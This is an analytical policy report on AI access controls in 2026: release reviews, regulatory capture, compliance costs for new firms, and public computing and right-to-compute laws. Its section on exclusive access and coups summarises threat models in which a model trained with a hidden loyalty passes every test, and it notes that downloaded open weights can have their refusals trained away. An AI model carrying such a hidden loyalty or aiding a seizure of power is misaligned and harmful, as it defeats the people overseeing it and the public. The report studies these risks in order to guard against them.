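Officials could also make approval depend on what a model says. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute a month before the executive order, Loesel (2026) argues that officials can extract concessions because a company earns nothing from a finished model while the government holds it back. They might begin by asking for protection against cyberweapons, and a later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. As an example, Loesel claims that China's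 light registration system became a licensing regime because officials withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology.

The Center finds it easy to imagine the Trump administration secretly making such demands, and cites the administration's order against "woke AI". That order concerns models that federal agencies buy, so it is only indirect evidence of what officials would ask of models for the public. Nobody has reported a demand about political content in the American release reviews, but a developer that had accepted one would have little reason to reveal it.

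Loesel proposed relying on voluntary testing by CAISI, which needed no new legal authority. The June suspension of Anthropic's models, despite the company's long cooperation with government testers, suggests that voluntary testing offers less protection than it seemed to in May. Even when testing is voluntary, companies may take part knowing that another office can punish them.

### Companies and officials in alliance

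Companies and officials may also gain power together. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, published six days after the executive order, describes governing by controlling the points through which goods, money or information must pass. Whoever controls such a point can reward allies, punish enemies and set the rules for everyone else.

The essay argues that the order could enable this kind of control, because nothing in it requires officials and developers ever to release a model beyond the trusted partners they choose. The White House gains influence it could not lawfully impose without Congress, and the leading companies gain the state's backing and some protection against newcomers. The order says officials will design the framework "with AI developers" and names no other group. Within a day of its signing, the law firm A&O Shearman was advising companies to approach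 agencies early and position themselves as trusted partners. The essay takes this as a sign of patronage, though a competent lawyer would also give that advice under vague rules.

Events since then only partly fit the theory. Fable and GPT-5.6 both reached the public within weeks. Anthropic received the harshest treatment, although a cartel of leading companies would have tried to protect it. The August framework also exempts open-weight models, which such a cartel would have tried to restrict first. But officials explained the framework to large companies in August and withheld it from smaller ones.

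An alliance between the government and an AI company would be harder to detect than a dispute between them. The public learned about the Pentagon's demand because Anthropic refused it and then sued. If the company had quietly agreed, neither side would have had much reason to publish the terms.

### Would power spread without controls?

A few companies already controlled frontier AI before American officials began to delay releases, so controls can't be the only cause of concentration. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, explain why an unregulated market also tends towards concentration. Training a model is expensive regardless of how many people use it, but serving each additional customer costs little. If training costs F, serving a customer costs c and the company has n customers, its average cost per customer is F/n + c, which falls as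 n grows.

Suppose two companies each spend $2 billion on a model and $50 a year to serve each customer. The one with 100 million customers has an average cost of $70 per customer, and the one with 10 million has an average cost of $250. At a price of $100, the larger company would make a profit, but its rival would lose $150 on every customer. Leading companies also have advantages in data, talent and computing power. Vipra and Korinek add that a company that dominates models could extend its power into the products that other firms build on them.

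Serving costs have become more important since 2023 because models now often reason at length before they answer. If serving a customer cost $500 a year, the two averages would be $520 and $700, so the larger company would be cheaper by about a quarter instead of nearly three quarters. This may be one reason several frontier companies have survived. Vipra and Korinek predicted that one or a few producers would lead, and by 2026 the United States had about five frontier laboratories.

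Lifting every control would therefore leave frontier AI with a handful of companies, at least for now. But controls could strengthen those companies' position by shutting out the competitors that keep catching up. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months, and a licence that their developers couldn't obtain might stop them from competing in any country that enforced it. The present American framework doesn't have this effect, because it exempts open-weight models.

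Howard's preferred remedy, open release, also helps the powerful. Most people lack the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, while a government or company with 100,000 suitable chips could run about 1,500 copies at once. Open weights also remove the supplier's ability to refuse. Anthropic could object to mass surveillance because the Pentagon needed its cooperation, but a security ministry that downloads a model needs nobody's consent and can train away the model's refusals. Open release does give journalists, opposition parties and small states a tool that no one can withdraw, so its effect on the balance of power depends on whether these groups lack the model or the chips to run it.

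Regulators can also restrain companies. Howard feared that the companies would know far more than any government trying to oversee them, but a right of inspection, like the one in the SAFE AI Act, would reduce that advantage. Vipra and Korinek suggest treating the leading producers somewhat like public utilities, with rules on price, quality and equal access. An electric utility, for example, can't refuse to serve a factory because the factory competes with a friend of the utility's owner. Such rules also give officials power, but they direct that power toward preventing exclusion. Vipra and Korinek also warn that large companies may capture their regulator, in which case the same rules could protect incumbents.

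Less concentration can also create safety risks. Vipra and Korinek note that companies in close competition may release models too quickly and spend less on safety. A single producer would face less of this pressure, but a flaw in its model could affect the whole economy.

### Exclusive access and coups

The most extreme form of the worry is that a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, examines how this might happen. A would-be dictator has always needed many people to drive the tanks, run the ministries and arrest the opposition. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails. AI that could do their work would remove this check.

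Davidson and colleagues identify three routes to seizing power. An institution's leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which would pass every test and later act on that loyalty. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking or planning strategy. The heads of AI companies, heads of government and senior military officers are most likely to be in a position to try.

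This reasoning supports much of what Howard feared about exclusive access, but it leads to different advice. Davidson and colleagues want several independent parties to have access to the same capabilities, but they don't propose that developers publish every model. They want security strong enough to stop even a company's own executives from using a version without safeguards. They also recommend outside audits for hidden loyalties, military systems from more than one supplier, and rules that prevent any one person from directing enough AI systems to stage a coup. They would avoid a single national AI project unless it were necessary to reduce other risks.

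On this view, how many people have access and how independent they are matter more than whether the public has access. A legislature could better check the president's claims if it could use the same model as he does, even if the weights weren't public. By the same reasoning, a new model should go to both American parties or to neither.

The argument is theoretical, since nobody has carried out such a coup and today's systems can't replace an army. The February dispute illustrates a weakness in one proposed remedy, which is to have several suppliers. This makes it harder for one company to control the armed forces, but it also means that a company's refusal may achieve little if a competitor is ready to sign. Rules that bind every supplier would close that gap, and a legislature would have to make them because the executive is the customer.

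### Features that make abuse easier

Some access controls are much easier to abuse than others. The table compares four controls by their published rules, decision-makers and opportunities for review.

| Control | Criteria | Who decides | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos | None published | Commerce Department | Courts, on narrow grounds |
| August 2026 review framework | Unpublished | Officials from several agencies | None reported |
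| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Published | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | None; applicants can reapply to Anthropic |
| EU AI Act | Published | European Commission | EU Court of Justice |

Secret criteria make favouritism hard to prove. Under a public rule, a company that is refused can compare its case with an approved competitor's and complain. Without knowing the rule, it can't tell whether officials refused it because its model was more dangerous or because they disliked its executives. Publishing the criteria isn't enough by itself, since China's detailed published standards include political ones, but it lets people see what they are objecting to.

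Personal connections matter more when individual officials have discretion. Axios' *AI+ Government* described American policy in June as a "shadow AI policy", made through decisions about particular companies without clear rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "arbitrary". Some discretion is unavoidable while nobody knows exactly which test results show that a model is safe. It is less dangerous when several officials must agree and record their reasons than when one official can act alone after a phone call.

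Without court review, officials can use a weak or false reason for as long as the company can't afford to fight. Review has limits, as the two Anthropic rulings show, because judges may disagree about motive and defer to the government on national security. But the litigation forced the government to defend its actions and put the sequence of events on record. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for model weights should include free-speech protections, whether or not weights count as speech. These protections would be most useful against demands about content, which a company might otherwise accept so that it could launch its model.

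Officials can target punishment much more precisely if they can monitor use of a model as well as deny access to it. An official who can only block a model has to act against all its users, which is conspicuous and expensive. One who could also see who uses it, and for what, could cut off a single newspaper or campaign without affecting anyone else. All four controls in the table combine some form of inspection with a power to refuse or withdraw access, but only Anthropic's programme routinely connects that power to individual users' requests. If a government gained direct access to records of those requests, it could choose its targets without the company's help.

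## What controls cost new firms and users

Access controls can strengthen established companies even when officials apply them fairly, because complying takes money and time, and new firms have less of both. Users also face higher prices and later releases, and some products never launch. The size of these effects in AI is uncertain because most of the careful measurements come from other fields. The best direct evidence is from Italy, where the privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023.

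### The same requirement at different companies

Many compliance costs don't grow with the company. A developer needs roughly the same lawyers, security staff and outside auditors whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If these cost $2 million a year, they take up 20% of the budget of a start-up that spends $10 million, but only 0.02% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion.

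Lawmakers often exempt small companies or small models. The table shows the $2 million as a share of four invented companies' annual budgets.

| Company | No exemption | Budgets under $50 million exempt | Models under 10^25 operations exempt | Models under 10^26 operations exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with a $10 million budget and a small model | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Growing developer with a $100 million budget and a model of 2 × 10^25 operations | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0 |
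| AI company with a $10 billion budget and a model above 10^26 operations | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Retailer with a $10 billion budget and a small model | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0 | 0 |

Every exemption covers start-ups, but only the highest compute threshold exempts growing developers, which may be the most serious new competitors to established AI companies. A budget limit also discourages growth. A company whose budget rises from $49 million to $51 million would spend the entire increase on compliance, so it might prefer to stay small or sell itself to a company that already has a compliance department.

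A compute threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. Critics raised this objection to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). The bill's threshold was 10^26 operations, and a later amendment added a minimum computing cost of $100 million. At $2 per H100-hour, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million, so the amendment would have started to exempt developers once prices fell by about 28%.

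Working out whether an exemption applies can itself be expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computing used to produce artificial training data toward the threshold, and whether to count computing twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point. A company near the threshold would need engineers and lawyers to answer, and two states might answer differently. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather decide which companies to cover by a measure such as annual spending on AI research. Unlike a revenue limit, this would cover a rich laboratory with no sales, but it would exempt a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

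A $2 million cost hardly matters to frontier developers, because a new model costs them billions. It matters more to developers behind the frontier, where Vipra and Korinek expected quite intense competition, and to the many small firms that build products on other companies' models.

### Delay and uncertainty

A delay can cost a start-up more than the paperwork does. A company that spends $10 million a year and has nothing to sell before its first release spends $2.5 million during a three-month review. A large company may lose more in dollars, but it can still sell its old model.

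Uncertainty mainly affects investors. Suppose a $10 million investment in a start-up returns $15 million if officials allow the release and nothing if they refuse. With a 20% chance of refusal, the average return is $12 million. With a 40% chance, it is $9 million, so a sensible investor would not invest even though most applications would succeed. A large company facing the same odds would have the same problem, but its odds are probably better because it has dealt with the officials before.

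Unclear rules may drive away customers as well. Senate Democrats claimed in August that the Trump administration's lack of clarity had led more American companies to turn to cheaper Chinese AI, according to Fortune (2026). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked for clear rules instead of "constantly changing dictates". The Democrats' claim is a political one without a measurement behind it, and companies may have switched to save money.

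### Why an established company might want regulation

A company that can easily afford to comply with a rule may profit from it. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The few companies that gain have good reason to lobby, while millions of customers each lose too little to fight back. One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, which tended to be stricter where trucks were a greater threat to the railways. Economists use the term regulatory capture for cases where an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises.

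Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a narrower mechanism in 1983, which they called raising rivals' costs. A dominant company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its competitors more, allowing the company to charge higher prices or win their customers. Unlike a price war, this doesn't require the company to lose money first. Suppose small competitors are about to take 1% of the sales of a company that sells $10 billion a year. If a $2 million requirement stops them, the company keeps $100 million in sales and comes out ahead if its profit margin on those sales is above 2%.

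Vipra and Korinek list strategic lobbying and predatory pricing as ways for leading AI companies to keep newcomers out. An incentive to lobby for this purpose doesn't show that companies do it, and the leading developers backed away from licensing after 2023, which counts against the simplest version of the theory. But they could still gain from the milder rules that many now prefer, because a company that has already written a safety framework has paid most of the fixed cost of complying with a law that requires one.

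### Apps and websites after Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the most studied recent example of a rule that is costly for digital companies. It applies to firms of any size, anywhere in the world, that handle the personal data of people in the EU.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%. The apps that disappeared had few users, so their loss probably mattered little. The fall in new apps is more worrying because the number that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total, which suggests that developers can't tell in advance which apps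 will succeed. Janßen and colleagues used an economic model to estimate that the law would eventually reduce the value that consumers get from apps by 32%, not counting the value of better privacy.

They also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. The survey could not reach developers who had gone out of business, so the true shares may have been higher.

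The study's main weakness is that the law applied worldwide, which left almost no unaffected apps for comparison. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that the study probably overestimates how many apps the law removed, and that other factors may explain the change better. For instance, a clean-up of old apps by Google would look the same in the data. Janßen and colleagues answer this objection well for new apps, which also fell by about half in Apple's store. But the decline began before the law took effect, perhaps because developers anticipated it or because the market was filling up.

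Evidence with a comparison group also supports this. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found in 2021 that young technology companies in the EU received fewer investments after the law than similar American ones. The comparison is imperfect because American companies with European customers also had to comply.

The law also affected competition among companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after enforcement began, the sites cut their use of these suppliers for EU visitors by 15%. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration rose by 17%, and companies owned by Google and Facebook gained share. By the end of 2018 both changes had faded overall, but concentration remained higher among advertising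 suppliers, which regulators had examined most closely.

These findings apply best to small firms that make AI products for the public and would have to check identities or keep logs. An app costs little to make, so even a modest new expense can keep one from being made. The findings are a poor guide to frontier laboratories. A law that exempts small developers should also do less damage than GDPR, which covered almost everyone. The result for websites may also apply to customers of AI companies. For example, a bank that becomes responsible for its AI suppliers' conduct may drop the supplier it knows least, at least until the rules become familiar.

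### Licences for workers and approval of drugs

Occupational licensing requires people to get permission to work. Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas (2023) used American survey data to measure its effects in occupations that some states license and others don't. Licensing raised wages but reduced employment in an occupation by more than a quarter. It reduced the total value that workers and consumers got from the occupation by about 12%, and workers bore 70% of that loss. Prices rose, but consumers also valued licensed work more, which offset about 80% of the price increase.

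The comparison with AI is loose. A would-be hairdresser has to pay for months of training, while an AI developer has to pay for tests and security. The study also covers occupations that states disagree about licensing, so it doesn't show what would happen without licences for surgeons. And unlike a bad haircut, a dangerous model can harm people who never used it. A calculation based on wages and customers' willingness to pay would leave out that harm and underestimate the benefits of a good AI licence.

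Drug approval is a closer comparison, because the regulator judges a product and the danger can be grave. Sam Peltzman reported in 1973 that the number of new drugs fell from roughly 40 a year to about 16 after Congress tightened the American rules in 1962. But the decline had started earlier, and other countries had one too, so in 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain. From the start to the end of the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. On those figures, the stricter American rules may have halved the productivity of research, while something else caused the rest of the fall.

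In a later study (1990), Thomas separated companies by size. The rules severely reduced the research productivity of smaller American drug companies and did much less damage to the largest. The largest gained, because weaker competition increased their sales by more than the rules cost them. Salop and Scheffman had predicted this effect, but it doesn't prove that the large companies had asked for the rules for that reason.

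The benefits were also large. *Certified Safe* gives 17 as the number of American births harmed by thalidomide, while the drug harmed thousands of children abroad. The FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey had refused to approve it under the 1938 law. The losses that Peltzman measured came from the stricter law that followed, which played no part in her refusal.

An AI approval system would probably resemble drug approval more in its effect on small companies than in its effect on the number of products, because drug companies must run clinical trials that last for years and no current AI proposal demands anything as slow. If a future regulator asked for evidence on the scale of a clinical trial, the drug figures would become much more relevant.

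### The Italian ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 because of privacy concerns and let it return on April 28. The decision is useful for research because it surprised almost everybody, leaving companies no time to prepare, and because similar companies in neighbouring countries kept their access.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied about 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It found that the chance of a user publishing a finished version of a program on a given day fell by 50% after the ban began. The fall lasted two working days and appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. People still quote this early finding as a halving of programmers' output, but broader measures of activity did not clearly fall.

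The same economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which has a larger sample and different results. It compares over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain during the four working days before and after the ban.

| Group | Chance of productive activity on a given day | Chance of closing an issue, such as a reported bug |
|---|---|---|
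| All users | No clear change | Fell by about 32% |
| Less experienced (account opened in 2017 or later) | Rose by about 8% | No clear change |
| Experienced (account opened before 2017) | No clear change | Fell by about 39% |

Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the result for all users makes a fall in overall activity of more than about 4% unlikely. The large falls in closed issues start from a low level, since only about one user in 70 closed an issue on a typical day. The evidence that less experienced users increased their output is statistically weak, but there is stronger evidence that project owners accepted more of their proposed changes.

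Losing access may have helped some beginners by sparing them bad advice, or just a distraction. ChatGPT was often wrong about code in 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test of 517 programming questions in which 52% of its answers contained errors, and users missed the errors 39% of the time. Today's models are far better at programming, so this part of the result probably no longer holds. The ban was also easy to get around. GitHub's AI assistant still worked, and searches for tools that disguise a user's location jumped.

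Losses appear larger in share prices. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. Italian companies whose work ChatGPT could do or assist lost about 9% of their value during the ban relative to less exposed ones, and smaller and newer companies lost more. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly. One possible explanation is that ChatGPT had given small firms abilities that only large ones could afford before, so the ban protected the large ones.

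The 9% fall is too large to reflect only one month's lost work. If a company's shares are worth ten years of profits, losing a whole month's profit would reduce their value by less than 1%. Investors must have expected something worse, such as a longer ban or stricter European rules on AI. The exposed companies had not noticeably recovered two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits this explanation. The finding is therefore better evidence of the cost of uncertainty than of lost productivity.

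A later paper from the same group, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, measures work more directly. During the ban, financial analysts in Italy used less AI and published fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

### Losing a stronger model

A ban would probably disrupt programmers' work more now, because they rely on AI for more of it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) combined data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use. Those who had moved through all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, saved 180% more changes to their code than they otherwise would have. Finished releases rose by only 30%, since a program also needs testing, review and decisions about what to build. If losing the tools exactly reversed these gains, saved changes would fall by 64% and releases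 by 23%.

Such estimates are getting harder to make. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how much faster experienced developers work with AI by having them do some tasks without it. Many refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. This probably made the measured benefit too small, since the people who gain most from AI were missing from the study.

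The June 2026 suspension took away only Anthropic's newest model. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from all versions of its Copilot assistant on June 12, three days after adding it, but Anthropic's other models stayed available. A programmer who lost Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8 the same day. That programmer had the trouble of switching and, for less than three weeks, went without whatever advantage Fable 5 had over Opus 4.8.

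Nobody seems to have published a measurement of that cost. Anthropic's share-offering prospectus warns that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A prospectus has to list possible risks, so this warning isn't evidence that a loss has already occurred. The method used in Italy wouldn't work well here, because the suspension applied in every country at once. A researcher could instead compare programmers who had started using Fable with similar ones who hadn't, but three days of use would provide little data.

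### Estimates for AI laws

The best-known estimates for the EU's AI Act are from 2021, before lawmakers had finished it. They cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of the Act's duties for these systems don't apply yet. A study for the European Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The set-up cost would be 2% to 3% of one year's budget for a company that spends €10 million, and about 0.003% for one that spends €10 billion. Many companies, such as makers of medical devices, already have such a system and would pay much less.

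These figures don't cover the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added later. Those duties should cost most start-ups little, since the heaviest begin at 10^25 operations.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Little public information is available about what compliance has cost them. In an early estimate, the state's privacy agency put the first-year cost of a broader set of rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and security audits at $3.5 billion for about 52,000 businesses, or some $67,000 each on average. That figure included security audits not specific to AI, and the agency later narrowed the rules.

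Public cost estimates are weakest for the controls that matter most to access. Several of the estimates cover routine business software, while the cost of a frontier-model review, including the time a company's engineers spend on it and the sales the company loses, is not public.

### What new firms and users gain

Regulation can also help a new company by making it easier to trust. Suppose a hospital would pay $100,000 for a reliable AI note-taking tool and nothing for an unreliable one. If it thinks half of all unknown suppliers are reliable, it won't offer an unknown supplier more than $50,000. A certificate that the hospital believes would raise the offer to $100,000, so a reliable newcomer gains as long as the certificate costs less than $50,000 per sale. A famous company gains much less, because the hospital already trusts it. This benefit depends on honest testing, because the hospital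 can't use a certificate to identify reliable suppliers if every supplier can get one.

A common standard can save work too. A start-up that sells to twenty hospitals may have to answer twenty different security questionnaires. At 100 hours each, they would take 2,000 hours, about one employee's working year. A single 500-hour assessment that every hospital accepted would cut that work by three quarters. The saving disappears if each state or customer adds its own requirements.

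Preventing accidents protects companies that had no part in them. For nine hours, a fault at OpenAI let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Italy's regulator then banned ChatGPT nationwide, and Italian firms that relied on it lost value. A rule that prevented the fault might have cost OpenAI less than it saved those firms.

Users gain in ways that sales figures don't measure. After GDPR, for example, apps asked for less intrusive access to people's phones, though Janßen and colleagues found that this partly continued an earlier trend. Whether the gain was worth a smaller choice of apps depends on how much people value their privacy, which the study did not estimate.

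### Who saw the August framework

The most specific complaint about incumbents in 2026 is about access to information. According to Gold, officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of their talks about the August framework. In the September letter asking for the framework to be published, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations argued that the secrecy "disadvantages the work of smaller and open-source labs" and might lead to regulatory capture. The signatories are advocacy groups and think tanks, so they are arguing on behalf of small firms more than reporting their own experience.

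Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that "a variety of smaller companies" attended the August 4 meeting along with the large ones, so the exclusion was not complete. Both accounts can be true if officials invited a few small companies and left out most others. Neither describes how officials chose which companies to invite.

A developer that has read the framework knows which safeguards to build, can plan its launch date around the review, and can tell investors what to expect. Developers of open-weight models need the details less urgently because their models are exempt, but they can't tell how secure the exemption is.

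Stan (2026) presents the advantage as fact in the title, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The reports do establish that some companies saw the framework and others didn't, but nobody has shown that a smaller developer lost a customer, an investor or a launch as a result. To show that, a researcher would have to compare similar companies from the two groups, and the White House hasn't published a list of the companies that saw it.

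## Ways to keep access broad under safety rules

Governments can widen access by supplying computing power, by limiting their own freedom to restrict access, or by requiring companies to serve customers on fair terms. They can also write safety controls so that applicants get a prompt answer and can challenge a refusal.

### Public computing

The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers free access to government-funded supercomputers and donated commercial services. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF is making it permanent, according to Government Executive (2026). NSF has awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run it, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch,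 2026). The award covers coordination, an online portal and user support rather than new chips.

According to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), everyone on a project must work through an organisation physically based in the United States, though most of the machines are open to non-citizens. Applicants write a short proposal and get an answer within three months. Those accepted must finish within 12 months and make their results public.

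The machines on offer in January 2026 included about 1,360 chips of the H100 class, spread over five centres and shared with other scientists.

| Programme | Capacity | Budget | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | About 1,360 H100-class chips, plus older chips and donated services | $35 million over five years for operations | Researchers and teachers at organisations in the United States |
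| CalCompute (California) | None yet | None yet | Undecided |
| European AI factories | 15 sites planned by 2026; the largest machine has about 24,000 H100-class chips | €7 billion for European public supercomputing, 2021–2027 | Researchers and companies in the EU and associated countries |

A recent frontier training run might take 3 × 10^26 operations, which a developer with 100,000 H100s could perform in three months. The same run would take more than 17 years if one project used all of NAIRR's H100-class chips, and about a year on JUPITER in Germany, Europe's largest public machine. In 2025 the European Commission announced plans for up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, which would be enough for such a run.

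Advocates still quote an older, higher estimate of NAIRR's capacity. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* put its 2024 capacity at the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s, but 87.5% of that came from one supercomputer, Summit, which was due to close that October and isn't on the 2026 list.

CalCompute, a public cloud planned by the California Legislature, has not been built. The state would own and host it, within the University of California if possible, but the provision takes effect only when lawmakers appropriate money for it. The UC CalCompute Coalition, an advocacy group, lists the appropriation as pending. Until the money is appropriated, nobody can appoint the 14 people who are supposed to deliver a design by January 1, 2027. The coalition's comparison of public programmes is also the source of the European budget and number of sites given above.

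Demand for public computing exceeds supply. In 2024 reviewers endorsed 50 early NAIRR projects, but the programme had resources for only 35, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reports that the programme had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 by April 2025. In Australia, researchers asked for nearly three times the computing time available in the 2026 round, according to the Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre's *Record Demand Highlights Australia's Growing Need for Supercomputing Power*.

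More money would help keep access broad, but the Trump administration's budget request for NSF would cut the agency's AI spending from $965 million in 2025 to $655 million in 2027. Congress can change that request. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the chips for one run of 3 × 10^26 operations would cost about $417 million, nearly two thirds of the proposed 2027 amount. But the administration requested $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, according to R&D World.

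Public computing on this scale can support a great deal of research, but it can't produce a rival to the leading companies. The cloud company Voltage Park gave NAIRR one million H100-hours, according to NSF. That could give a hundred university groups 10,000 hours each, enough to test or adapt existing models, while a frontier developer with 100,000 chips would use it all in ten hours. The safety risk is small because the operator knows who its users are and decides how many chips each one gets.

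### Dependence on donors

Free computing can make researchers more dependent on the companies that already dominate AI. Antypas counted 266 NAIRR projects on government resources and 172 on industry ones, with some using both. By January 2026 the programme listed cloud offers from Amazon, Google and Nvidia as "on pause". Researchers may have used up the donations, since the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* warns that resources may disappear from the list once projects have claimed them. But a group that had built its software around one of those clouds would now have to pay for access or move to another system.

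Donors may also learn what researchers plan to do, because every supplier has representatives on the committee that matches approved projects with resources. Applicants can ask to be hidden from the companies, but only if they request government-funded machines alone.

Dependence can also influence what people study. Google published BERT, a language model, in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues report that the number of papers studying it at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. The release gave academics a tool they could not have afforded to build and gave Google a large group of outside researchers improving its technology.

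Turning donations down would leave many researchers with nothing, and Antypas concluded that the partnership offered much more than government could alone. Better terms would reduce the problem. Credits that work at any supplier make it easier for researchers to switch, and a donor could promise to support each project until it ends. Funding open models helps more, because researchers keep the model after the funding ends. NSF says it has put $75 million into fully open models for science, and Nvidia has put in $77 million.

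Some Californian colleges are setting up their own data centres and AI products, though they still work with commercial providers (Echelman, 2026, *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers*). A college that runs its own AI can't lose its model to a supplier's change of policy, but it probably still needs Nvidia's chips.

### A guaranteed share of compute

In 2024 Sam Altman suggested that everyone might one day receive a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or donate to a cause such as cancer research. This idea is often called universal basic compute. A government could provide it as chip time, answers from a particular model, or a voucher for any supplier.

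Giving each of 340 million Americans even one H100-hour a week would cost about $35 billion a year at $2 an hour, and would keep two million chips running day and night. Extending this to the whole world would cost more than $800 billion a year.

A cheaper version would require each large developer to set aside part of its capacity. Five per cent of 100,000 chips comes to about 44 million chip-hours a year, worth $88 million. Dividing that chip time among all Americans would be a poor way to support research, because each person would get less than eight minutes a year, while 10,000 research groups would get more than 4,000 hours each.

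If people could sell their shares of computing power, many would, and the scheme would become a cash payment whose main buyers might be the large AI companies. Banning sales would leave much of the computing power to go to waste. People could also pool their shares. About 1.3 million of them could together perform 10^26 operations in a year, so a pool that size would need the same oversight as any other large developer. A share wouldn't entitle its holder to use a model that its developer offers only to selected customers.

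### The right to compute

Right-to-compute laws limit what a government may forbid. Montana passed the first in 2025, according to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, which supports such laws. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) protects the right to own and use "computational resources" for lawful purposes. The term covers almost anything that processes information, including chips, software, algorithms and cloud services.

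A restriction that infringes people's rights to property and free expression must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts apply a similar test, strict scrutiny, to laws that restrict basic rights, and many laws fail it. Suppose Montana required a licence to train any model above 10^26 operations. The state would have to show that such models posed a grave danger and that a lighter measure, such as a duty to report the training run, wouldn't be enough. The licence would also cover harmless models of that size, which would weaken the state's case.

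The act's examples of compelling interests include preventing fraud, protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, stopping nuisances from data centres, and ensuring that critical facilities run by AI have a risk management policy. An early version of the bill required those facilities to be able to shut the AI down, but lawmakers replaced that requirement with the policy, which the operator can write after starting to use the system.

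Lawmakers in New Hampshire and Ohio also introduced right-to-compute measures in 2025. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts bills for conservative state legislators, adopted a model version.

The Montana act binds only the state and its local governments and does not affect federal law, so it would not have helped a Montana company that lost access to Fable 5 in June. Its main effect is to make state safety rules, including good ones, harder to pass and defend.

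### A duty to serve

A right to compute also gives no one a claim against a company. A Montana resident may own a computer, but a company may still refuse them an account. To change that, a law would have to impose a duty on the company.

In the nineteenth century, some American railways gave large shippers secret discounts, which helped Standard Oil defeat smaller refiners. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required reasonable rates and banned undue preference for particular customers. A similar law for AI could require developers to publish their terms, serve anyone who meets them, charge similar customers the same price and explain each refusal. Even a start-up that competes with a model's developer could then buy access to the model.

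The exception for safety would be hard to write. If a company may refuse only customers it can prove are dangerous, it will have to serve some dangerous customers because it lacks proof. If suspicion is enough, it can refuse a competitor by claiming to suspect it. One compromise would let the company suspend an account at once but make it justify the decision to a regulator within a few days. A company without enough chips would still have to turn some customers away, and the law would need rules for how it chooses them.

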